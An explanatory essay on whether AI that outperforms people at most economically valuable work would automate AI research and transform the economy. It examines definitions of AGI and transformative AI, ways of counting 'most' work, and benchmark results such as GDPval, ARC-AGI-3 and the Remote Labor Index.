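# The economic-value criterion for transformative AI and the automation of AI research

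## The claim, and the background it needs

Under the economic-value criterion, an artificial intelligence (AI) system counts as very advanced if it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in nearly those words in its charter. The criterion is attractive because people already put a price on work, while general intelligence has no agreed definition.

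The test is often accompanied by the further claim that an AI that beats people at most paid work could surely build AI too, since building AI is itself well-paid work. On this argument, its successors would be even better at building AI, and together they would change everything. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* quotes an early version of this idea from the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring on an "intelligence explosion". Good had in mind a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. The economic-value criterion requires only that an AI beat people at most paid work, which need not include building AI.

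The claim runs together three statements, each of which could be true without the others:

- the criterion: AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work;
- the automation: AI has taken over the labour that builds AI;
- the transformation: the economy changes as much as it did in the industrial revolution.

The criterion implies that AI development is automated only if the work of building AI falls within the "most" of paid work that AI does better than people. An AI could outperform people at 60 percent of all paid work, measured by value, without outperforming them at AI research. Far fewer people do that research than teach, sell, drive or nurse, so leaving it out would barely change the total. Building AI also involves two kinds of work. AI research improves the models by choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading results. AI production makes and runs everything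 physical that the models depend on, meaning chips, chip factories, data centres and power. A system that exists only as software might take over all of the research and still need people, such as electricians, for production.

For automated research at a handful of AI companies to transform the whole economy, it would have to make AI improve faster, and the better AI would then have to change how people grow food, treat patients and put up buildings. Someone can accept that AI will do all the research at OpenAI and still doubt either step.

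Meeting the criterion could also lead to transformation directly, without any contribution from AI research. If machines can do most of the valuable work, output depends less on how many people there are to do it, even if AI never improves again. The difficulty is the gap between capability and deployment. Read literally, the criterion describes what AI systems could do if people used them, but the transformation happens only if firms, hospitals and governments put that ability to use.

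### Where "transformative AI" comes from

AI that would bring about such an event is usually called "transformative AI". In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and wanted a term for the systems it had in mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The definition depends only on a system's effects, so a system could lack consciousness and many human abilities and still qualify if it changed the world enough. Karnofsky's example is an AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as happened in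 the industrial revolution, even if it is bad at other things.

Karnofsky thought the rough definition left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed one, under which an AI counts if it fits any of three descriptions. The first is an AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. The second is an AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or wages. The third is an AI that is itself the driving technology, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. The second description closely resembles the economic-value criterion. Karnofsky expected that a system with such broad abilities would far surpass people in some fields, and so would probably fit one of the other descriptions too. He wrote that anything that met the detailed definition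 would "quite likely" meet the rough one, but neither strictly implies the other. The step from doing most jobs to transforming the economy was therefore explicitly a forecast from the start.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition pictured too small a change, perhaps because of talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much more modest. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change in them after the original industrial revolution was far larger than any caused by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek (2024) estimates that living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the industrial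 revolution.

That still leaves open what would count as comparable. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, set four existing definitions side by side, Karnofsky's among them, and found them all somewhat ambiguous. One spoke of "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying what makes a change radical. Another placed transformative AI anywhere between a narrow task and superintelligence, which is a lot of room. They proposed three levels instead. All of them require practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it, and the levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is:

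| Level | Reach of the change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | As broad, and extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

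Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radical level, while their plain "transformative" level is comparable to electricity. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be transformative and still expect very different things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought the radical level would most likely come from systems able to perform the majority of economically relevant tasks, which is again close to the criterion. They acknowledged that some would doubt whether even human-level AI could match the industrial revolution on its own.

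In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set the threshold for transformative AI at growth in total factor productivity of at least 3 to 5 times historical averages, as reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It rises when people find better ways to use what they already have. If it had been growing at 1 percent a year, the threshold would be 3 to 5 percent, and productivity would double in 14 to 23 years instead of 70.

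*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), an earlier draft of the agenda, mentions a much higher threshold from Open Philanthropy's work on growth, which is output rising by at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the average rate of the industrial age. Output and productivity growth are not directly convertible, but an economy could comfortably exceed the productivity threshold while its output grew far more slowly than 30 percent a year. Anything that grows at 3 percent a year takes about a century to increase twentyfold. At 5 percent it takes about sixty years, and at 30 percent between eleven and twelve. A growth threshold also needs a duration, since a single year of fast growth may just be a recovery from a bad one.

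The same economists do not always define the term by growth. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes the technology by what it can do. It borrows the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, meaning millions of systems at or beyond the level of the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), likewise defines it as AI that spreads easily and surpasses human intellect in most domains. These descriptions suit papers that assume the technology and work out its consequences, but they cause a problem for the claim about the economic-value criterion. If "transformative" already means "better than people at most things", then a system that passes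 the test is transformative by definition, before it has changed anything. Karnofsky's rough definition separates the ability from its effects, so the direct link between them still has to be argued for.

### How AI research works

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers, which a computer adjusts little by little as it works through training data. Researchers choose the design, the data and the procedure for adjusting the numbers, but they don't write in the model's abilities by hand. They train the model and then find out what it can do. Much of AI research is therefore experimental, and the daily work is more like chemistry than pure mathematics.

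*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four stages: coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. These stages roughly follow Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). Chan, Padarath and colleagues count research on safety and security as AI R&D, alongside research that makes models more capable.

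Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at arithmetic if its training data included more worked solutions. She first has to decide whether to test this before the dozen other ideas on her list. To design the experiment, she has to collect or generate the solutions, write the code that feeds them in, and debug it. If the model is small, running the experiment may take a single command. If it is large, she has to spread the work efficiently across many machines and watch for signs of failure. Experienced people rely on rules of thumb for this and intervene during the run. She then analyses whether the model improved at arithmetic or memorised the answers, and whether it got worse at something else. Her findings suggest the next experiment, and she repeats the process.

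Experiments need computing power, or compute. To test an idea about training, a researcher generally has to train a model, often more than once, because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Each run ties up specialised chips that the company could otherwise use to serve customers or train its next flagship model. According to Korinek, the compute behind leading models grew fourfold every year for fifteen years, or about a billionfold in total, and by the end of 2024 training one cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A team that doubles its stock of ideas does not get twice as many answers unless it also gets more chips or learns to test ideas with less compute. Compute is therefore a possible bottleneck, an input that stays scarce and limits overall progress however fast everything else becomes. The need for compute also makes it more valuable to choose ideas well,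 since a bad choice wastes machine time as well as the researcher's own.

Korinek's figures also give a rough idea of how much AI research contributes. He cites an estimate that algorithms became two and a half times more efficient each year, which, combined with the fourfold yearly growth in compute, makes a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Better algorithms are a direct product of AI research. The growth in compute owes more to investors' money and to AI production, and automating software development does not by itself build chip factories.

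### Tasks and jobs

A task is a single piece of work with a recognisable result, such as fixing a bug or marking an essay. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. The standard inventory for the United States is the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a public database sponsored by the Department of Labor. For each of roughly 900 occupations, it lists the typical tasks, rates their importance and frequency, and describes the skills, knowledge and abilities required. A schoolteacher's tasks, for example, include preparing lessons, keeping order and meeting parents. O*NET does not put a price on each task, and employers pay wages for whole jobs, so anyone who wants to estimate the economic value of a task has to choose a rule for dividing up the wage.

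Whether one counts tasks or jobs makes a large difference. In their 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an analysis of over 18,000 tasks, which estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would significantly affect at least a tenth of the tasks in 80 percent of American jobs, and at least half of the tasks in 19 percent. Chatterji and colleagues point out that when part of a job is automated, demand for the remaining tasks may expand, or the firm may lay people off.

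The list of tasks also changes over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this objection to the investor Vinod Khosla's proposed milestone of AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. People have probably already automated more than 80 percent of the work their ancestors did in 1800, and they found other things to do. A percentage of tasks therefore means little unless it specifies whose tasks are counted and from which year.

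The national inventory is too coarse for AI research, since its nearest heading, computer and information research scientists, covers much besides AI. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ is a first attempt at a finer list. It divides the research workflow of a leading AI company into six categories and over sixty tasks. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far it thought current AI automates it. A system might score 5 for writing code and 1 for deciding which experiment should get the chips, in which case the researcher's job would change considerably but still exist.

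## What it means to outperform people at most economically valuable work

### From the employment test to the "AGI era"

The idea of judging AI by the jobs it could do is older than OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". He argued, in a passage that Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes, that human-level AI would necessarily be able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. The sample jobs on his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so he was not thinking only of desk work.

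Nilsson at first wanted programs to perform the jobs. He then settled for the ability to automate them, partly because he expected many of the jobs to disappear, as buggy-whip making had. In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) leaned towards his test over three others. It suggested drawing up a fixed list of important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a truck driver's licence. MIRI admitted that this was a little unfair to the machine, since probably no human could pass all the exams.

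Karnofsky's 2016 test is more exact. AI meets it if it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs "and/or" wages in 2016.

Two years later, OpenAI defined AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Karnofsky's test because the systems have to beat people, not just do the same work at a similar cost. It is otherwise looser, because it doesn't set a date, mention cost, or specify a unit for counting "most". In 2019, *The OpenAI Mission*, by company founders Brockman and Sutskever, replaced "highly autonomous systems" with "automated systems" in the definition without explaining the change.

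The vagueness became a commercial problem when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI intended to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies, so someone would eventually have to decide when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that the two companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

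That is a very different test from the one in the charter. The sum is less than a thousandth of the goods and services the world produces each year, which are worth more than $100 trillion. A company might earn it from a popular product that doesn't outperform anyone. Competition might also keep earnings very low for a system that outperforms people at everything, if several rivals sold one just as good.

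In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so (OpenAI, 2025). That arrangement lasted until April 27, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

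OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted by Siegler).

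Brockman did not say which definition he had in mind. The Next Web (*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026) gave OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which does not mention work. TechRepublic (*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, 2026) noted that the launch materials included no result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. The blog Tech Trenches complained that the charter's definition was at least checkable, because it "pointed at payroll", while nobody can check a personal judgment. That is fair, but the charter can be checked only after someone settles what its words mean, and nearly all of them can be read in ways that lead to opposite verdicts.

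### Outperform whom, and at what

Suppose a firm pays a bookkeeper $100 for each set of accounts she reconciles, and she makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of the sets. An AI does the same work in a minute for $1 but makes a serious mistake in 10 percent. The AI is faster and cheaper but less accurate, so the firm has to know what a mistake costs to compare them overall. If a mistake costs $500 to fix, the average cost per set is $110 for the bookkeeper and $51 for the AI. If it costs $5,000, the averages are $200 for the bookkeeper and $501 for the AI. The AI outperforms the bookkeeper whenever a mistake costs less than about $1,240, so the same system could outperform her at a corner shop but not at a bank where mistakes cost more.

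Judging machines by cost alone gives absurd results. AI Impacts (2014) pointed out that companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and that in this sense a microscope might be "super-human". Ignoring cost also fails, because a system that does excellent legal work for ten times a lawyer's fee would not replace many lawyers. Brockman argued at the Astra launch that customers should look at the price per completed task. By that measure, an expensive model that gets a job right the first time can be cheaper than one that needs dozens of retries. Karnofsky's condition of similar cost is also easiest to apply per completed task.

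Whether an AI meets the criterion also depends on whether it must outperform people at single tasks or at whole jobs. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an uncorrected mistake at any step spoils the result. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and never notices its errors, will finish about 60 percent of jobs correctly. A person who gets each step right only 90 percent of the time, but catches and fixes nine in ten of her mistakes, will finish about 90 percent correctly. The AI does much worse at the job even though it is more likely to get each step right on the first try. *AGI*, from the evaluation group METR, avoids this problem by defining the term as AI that automates nearly all non-physical work at an "expert level", including difficult projects that last for months.

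METR's phrase "expert level" also specifies whom the AI has to beat. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems on a scale that, as METR summarises it, runs from matching unskilled humans to outperforming all skilled ones. An AI might write a better legal brief than the average adult but a worse one than any practising lawyer. Nobody hires the average adult to write legal briefs, so a criterion about paid work only makes sense if it compares the AI with people who do that work for a living. This makes the test hard, because the AI is compared with different specialists in every occupation.

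The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, which leaves open whether many systems may share the work. MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" made of many programs, each excellent at one thing, and said it would not be generally intelligent because it might fail at any problem its parts did not cover. A large enough collection of such programs could still outperform people at most paid work. Using such a collection would seem like cheating on a test of general intelligence, but it makes no difference to an employer whether one program or many do the work.

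### Most of what

In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers all work the same hours. Sixty do manual work at $20 an hour, 25 do office work at $40, and 15 do expert work at $120. An official inventory lists 100 tasks, of which 30 are manual, 55 office and 15 expert. The table gives the scores of three possible AI systems under three ways of counting.

| The AI outperforms people at | Share of tasks | Share of hours | Share of wages |
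|---|---|---|---|
| Office work only | 55% | 25% | 25% |
| Office and expert work | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Manual work only | 30% | 60% | 30% |

The office system does "most" work only if we count tasks, and that result depends largely on how finely the inventory divides office work. The manual system passes only if we count hours. The system that does both office and expert work passes by tasks and by wages, though 60 of the 100 workers still do something it can't.

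The word "valuable" in the criterion favours counting by wages, which is probably the best of the three counts but has drawbacks. It gives no weight to a parent's care of her own children until she pays someone else to do it. It also gives an office worker in Zurich far more weight than a farm worker in Malawi, which matters because Karnofsky counted work across the whole world. A count of jobs weights the two workers equally. His "and/or" lets a system pass on either count, so the second and third systems in the table would both pass, though neither would if he had required both.

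Whether manual work counts matters even more. Nilsson included cleaners, and the charter doesn't exclude them, but METR's definition covers only non-physical work. The AI that does all office and expert work scores 40 percent by hours if manual work counts and 100 percent if it doesn't. Two people could therefore agree on what the AI can do and disagree about whether it outperforms people at most work. A definition that leaves out physical work also leaves out much of the work of producing AI.

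### Autonomous, and in use

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (Business Standard) divides the charter's definition into breadth, which means being good at many kinds of work, and autonomy, which means doing that work without a person directing every action. A system can be good at a kind of work without doing it autonomously. Suppose a lawyer used to spend ten hours on a contract, and now an AI drafts it while she spends one hour checking. The firm needs 90 percent less of her time per contract. Yet the AI completes no contracts on its own, so it scores zero on this work under Karnofsky's "unaided", though one could argue for nearly full marks under the looser "automated systems" of 2019.

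Business Standard judged that Astra moved further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took 75 minutes. Tech Trenches reports a rise from 13.3 to 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a multi-step workflow. That is a big improvement, but still well short of what an employer would expect from a person doing the same work unsupervised.

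Autonomy is a property of the AI system, but deployment also depends on other people. An AI might read X-rays more accurately than any radiologist in a country where the law requires a radiologist to sign every report. It would meet a criterion based on capability but not one based on what it does in practice, because the radiologists would all still be working. Nilsson and Karnofsky both explicitly chose capability. The charter's "outperform" could mean either, although capability is the more natural reading, since one can outperform someone in a trial without taking her job. Even the reported profit test formally required only the "ability" to generate $100 billion, though it is hard to see how OpenAI would have demonstrated that ability without making the money.

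Whether "outperform" refers to capability or deployment affects how much follows from meeting the criterion. An AI that meets a capability test may still be a long way from general use. A deployment test is much harder to meet, but an economy in which AI does most of the valuable work has already changed enormously and is close to transformation. METR also lists a definition, attributed to Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, under which AGI means 10 percent growth in world output. That definition measures transformation almost directly, which leaves little question of whether meeting it would lead to transformation. The rest of the argument is therefore more informative if "outperform" refers to capability.

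### Work that loses its value when machines do it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues objected to Khosla's milestone on the grounds that people find other things to do once machines take over their work. In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius (2024) raises the same objection to the whole economic definition. He argues that once a technology outperforms people at some valuable work, that work becomes less valuable and people move on. A thousand years ago most people farmed. Machines and animals took over much of that labour, and the farmers' descendants became management consultants, rheumatologists and software developers, which nobody in the year 1000 could have predicted. Togelius thinks it preposterous to claim that a technology would be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it.

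A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a product needs two kinds of work, A and B, always in the same proportion. Out of every $100 of cost, A takes $60 and B takes $40. An AI now learns to do A as well as people do and cuts its cost by 90 percent, to $6. Work B still costs $40, so the whole product costs $46, which is 46 percent of the old price. The share of A in the total has fallen from 60 percent to

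0.06 / (0.06 + 0.40) = 0.06 / 0.46 ≈ 13 percent.

Before the price change, the AI could do most of the valuable work. Afterwards it can do only about an eighth of it, although the AI itself hasn't changed. The cost of A fell by 90 percent in this example, but any fall of more than a third would make A less than half of the total, because the two kinds of work are worth the same when A costs $40. If one counts only wages that people still earn, A has no weight because nobody now earns anything from it, and the AI outperforms people at none of the remaining work.

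The result in this example depends on buyers using A and B in a fixed proportion. If they respond to the lower price by using ten times as much A for every unit of B, they still spend $60 on A and $40 on B, and A's share does not change. If they use even more A, its share rises. Farming followed the fixed-proportion pattern more closely, because people who can afford ten times as much grain do not eat ten times as much. Nobody knows which pattern most cognitive work would follow, and different kinds of work could follow different patterns.

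Karnofsky had in effect answered the objection eight years before Togelius made it, by fixing the list of work at a date. Statisticians do something similar when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. With the weights from before the price change, the AI in the example scores 60 percent however cheap A becomes, so its success alone can no longer change the verdict.

Fixing the date keeps the list of work stable, but the list becomes outdated. With weights from the year 1000, tractors and combine harvesters would pass easily, which is an odd result for a test of intelligence. It is the right result for a test of whether the economy is about to change, because machines that could do most of the work of the year 1000 did help bring about a different economy. A transformation is a change from an earlier state, so it makes sense to use the work people did in that state. Togelius's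 objection is therefore stronger against the criterion as a definition of general intelligence than as a predictor of economic change. His point about new work still applies with a fixed date, however, because an AI could master every task on the 2016 list and leave people fully employed at tasks that nobody had thought of in 2016.

Whether that would happen depends on how well AI learns the new tasks. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett defines AGI as technology that can substitute for human workers in all labour tasks, and warns that it may break the historical pattern in which automation created at least as many opportunities as it destroyed. If AI can take up each new occupation as soon as people invent it, displaced workers have no new jobs to move into. Barnett assumes such a technology, which Togelius calls implausible. The economic-value criterion is much weaker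 than Barnett's definition because it requires only "most" work, so an AI could satisfy it without being able to take up every new occupation.

### Learning new work as the real test

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit whose founders include the AI researcher François Chollet, thinks a test of general intelligence should measure this ability to learn something unfamiliar. In its view, the test should measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, and a list of skills the system already has is weak evidence of that. A developer can train a system for each occupation on a list, and the system may pass every exam without being able to learn an occupation that is missing from the list, whereas a newly hired person usually picks up an unfamiliar job in weeks.

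*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around this idea. It consists of abstract, turn-based environments, similar to small puzzle games, that the AI has never seen. The AI receives no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and infer the goal. The score takes account of how many actions the AI needs compared with people, so trying everything until something works is a poor strategy.

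According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent in a set-up that preserved its internal reasoning between requests, and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Some commentators distrusted the higher score because of the special set-up. That is a reasonable worry when comparing companies' models, but the higher score seems more relevant to what a system could do at work, since no employer would make a worker forget her reasoning after every move. By November 2026 the gap was no longer a reason to doubt the leading models in general, because ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72.

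The foundation does not regard this as proof of AGI. As Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, its organisers noted that the environments are closed and deterministic and do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. In an office, unlike in a puzzle game, the rules change, colleagues withhold information, and it may take months to find out that a decision was wrong. Astra's scores at the same launch were 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Quickly learning the rules of a small, unfamiliar environment is evidently a different ability from finishing a long, ordinary office task, at least for now. The foundation has identified something that the economic-value criterion leaves out, but its test can't replace the criterion.

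### Why people still want an economic test

Machines have often passed tests of AI in disappointing ways. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellect, and that I. J. Good still regarded grandmaster chess as a signpost to ultra-intelligence in 1976. The machines that later beat the best players could only play chess. MIRI expected the Loebner Prize, a version of the Turing test, to require a program to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation, where evasive jokes help as much as understanding.

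Competence at paid work is hard to fake for long. A program that only appears to do bookkeeping well will eventually leave a firm with accounts that do not balance, and the firm has every reason to find out. This is a good reason to observe real work over months, but it gives much less support to short tests that imitate work, because a developer can train for those as for any exam. The economic test is also public, unlike a private judgment about intelligence. Governments publish what people earn and what their occupations involve, and anyone can use the figures to dispute a company's claim. The test also concerns something people have reason to care about whatever they believe about machine minds. *Beyond the Turing Test*, written under the name amistrongeryet, says the key question about AI is whether it can "hold down a job".

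*How to test for artificial general intelligence* describes a proposed "Turing-AGI Test" that combines this with the ARC Prize's concern for learning. A judge designs several days of work that a remote employee could do through a computer. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The developer cannot prepare for one known exam because the judge chooses the job, and the candidate has to learn from the training and feedback. The test leaves out manual work, and a few days are too short to reveal whether a system can run a project for half a year. A judge who spent three days on each of the roughly 900 occupations in O*NET would need almost eleven years of working days, so anyone who runs such a test has to choose a sample of occupations.

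## How performance on valuable work is tested, and what the tests show

OpenAI's GDPval, the best-known test of AI on a broad sample of paid work, covers 44 occupations. To choose them, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the O*NET tasks of every occupation, and counted an occupation as digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks were, weighted by importance and frequency. People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, out of more than $10 trillion in total American wages, so even a perfect score would directly cover less than a third of paid work by value.

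Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had done. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a report or a set of slides. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn notes and screenshots into a manual for handling reservations. Reviewers checked each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average, though half take four hours or less. Each occupation has 30 tasks, so concierges count as much as software developers, even though software developers earn far more in total.

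OpenAI bases its published scores on 220 of the tasks. A grader from the same occupation sees the request, the files and at least two unlabelled products, one of them by a human expert, and ranks the products. Each comparison takes over an hour. Each model attempts each task three times, and three people grade each attempt. Graders could sometimes guess which model had made a product, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and xAI's model, Grok, occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

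In September 2025 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders judged as good as the expert's or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons. A 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues reported a higher top figure of roughly 74 percent. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, attribute that figure to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and split it into 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties, which leaves the human expert winning 26 percent of the time. By February 2026, AI outperformed professionals on these tasks by this measure.

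When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, the experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3 percent that were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of its comparisons, so roughly 2 percent of everything it produced would have been catastrophic. Whether an employer can accept that rate depends on how much damage a mistake would do, as in the bookkeeper example.

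The same team estimated how much time a professional saves by letting a model try first. The average task takes a person 404 minutes and GPT-5 about 4.5 minutes, so GPT-5 is 90 times faster. But the professional then has to spend about 109 minutes checking the product, and if it isn't good enough she does the whole task herself. With GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

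which is only 1.12 times faster than working alone. On these figures a model has to succeed about 28 percent of the time before it saves anything. GPT-4o managed 12.5 percent and made the professional slower. A success rate of 74 percent would give a speed-up of about 1.85, and a model that never failed would give 3.6, as long as somebody still spent 109 minutes checking each product. The calculation ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would count against the model, and the time supervisors spend checking human work, which would count in its favour.

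### Scores that compare models only with each other

Expert graders are expensive, so the testing company Artificial Analysis runs an automated version called GDPval-AA. It gives models the 220 public tasks and, as Brand and Burnham describe it, has another model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, choose the better of two models' products. The results feed into an Elo rating, the system that chess players use. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected win rate is

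1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the time. Only differences between ratings matter. One could add 500 points to every model's rating and all the predictions would stay the same. To find out where professionals stand on the scale, somebody would have to enter their work in the contest, and GDPval-AA leaves it out.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) ranked that model first in February, with 1,633 points. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that by the summer Claude Opus 5 had 1,861 points on a second version of the test, over 100 more than Claude Fable 5. These ratings are good evidence that newer models do better office work than older ones, but they don't show whether the leading model does better work than a human accountant.

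OpenAI's later figures are similarly limited because they compare one model with another. The company now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The 74 percent figure from early 2026 therefore remains the useful one for the economic-value criterion, although much stronger models have come out since.

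### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of work that people have already done, mostly for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added some projects from elsewhere, discarded more than half of the total, and kept 240. These took over 6,000 hours to complete and were priced at about $144,000 in total. The average project took 29 hours, though half took less than 11.5. One project was to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone, and another was to produce a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

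The AI receives the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether the project counts as automated. To count, the AI's work must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client must be willing to accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but agreement is easy when nearly all of the AI's attempts fail. Mazeika and colleagues expect the rate to drop as the AI's work improves.

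In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, automated six of the 240 projects (2.5 percent). Those six were worth $1,720 in total. Many failures were crude, such as corrupt files, drawings made of basic shapes, and videos that ran 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had raised the top score to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. The centre had first announced 16.1 percent for Fable 5, but that figure covered only 218 projects because the American government restricted access to the model before the team could evaluate the other 22, as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains.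 Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6 percent if it had failed all 22. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, now lists its score as 15.80 percent. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 came out after this round of testing, so the best rate today is probably higher.

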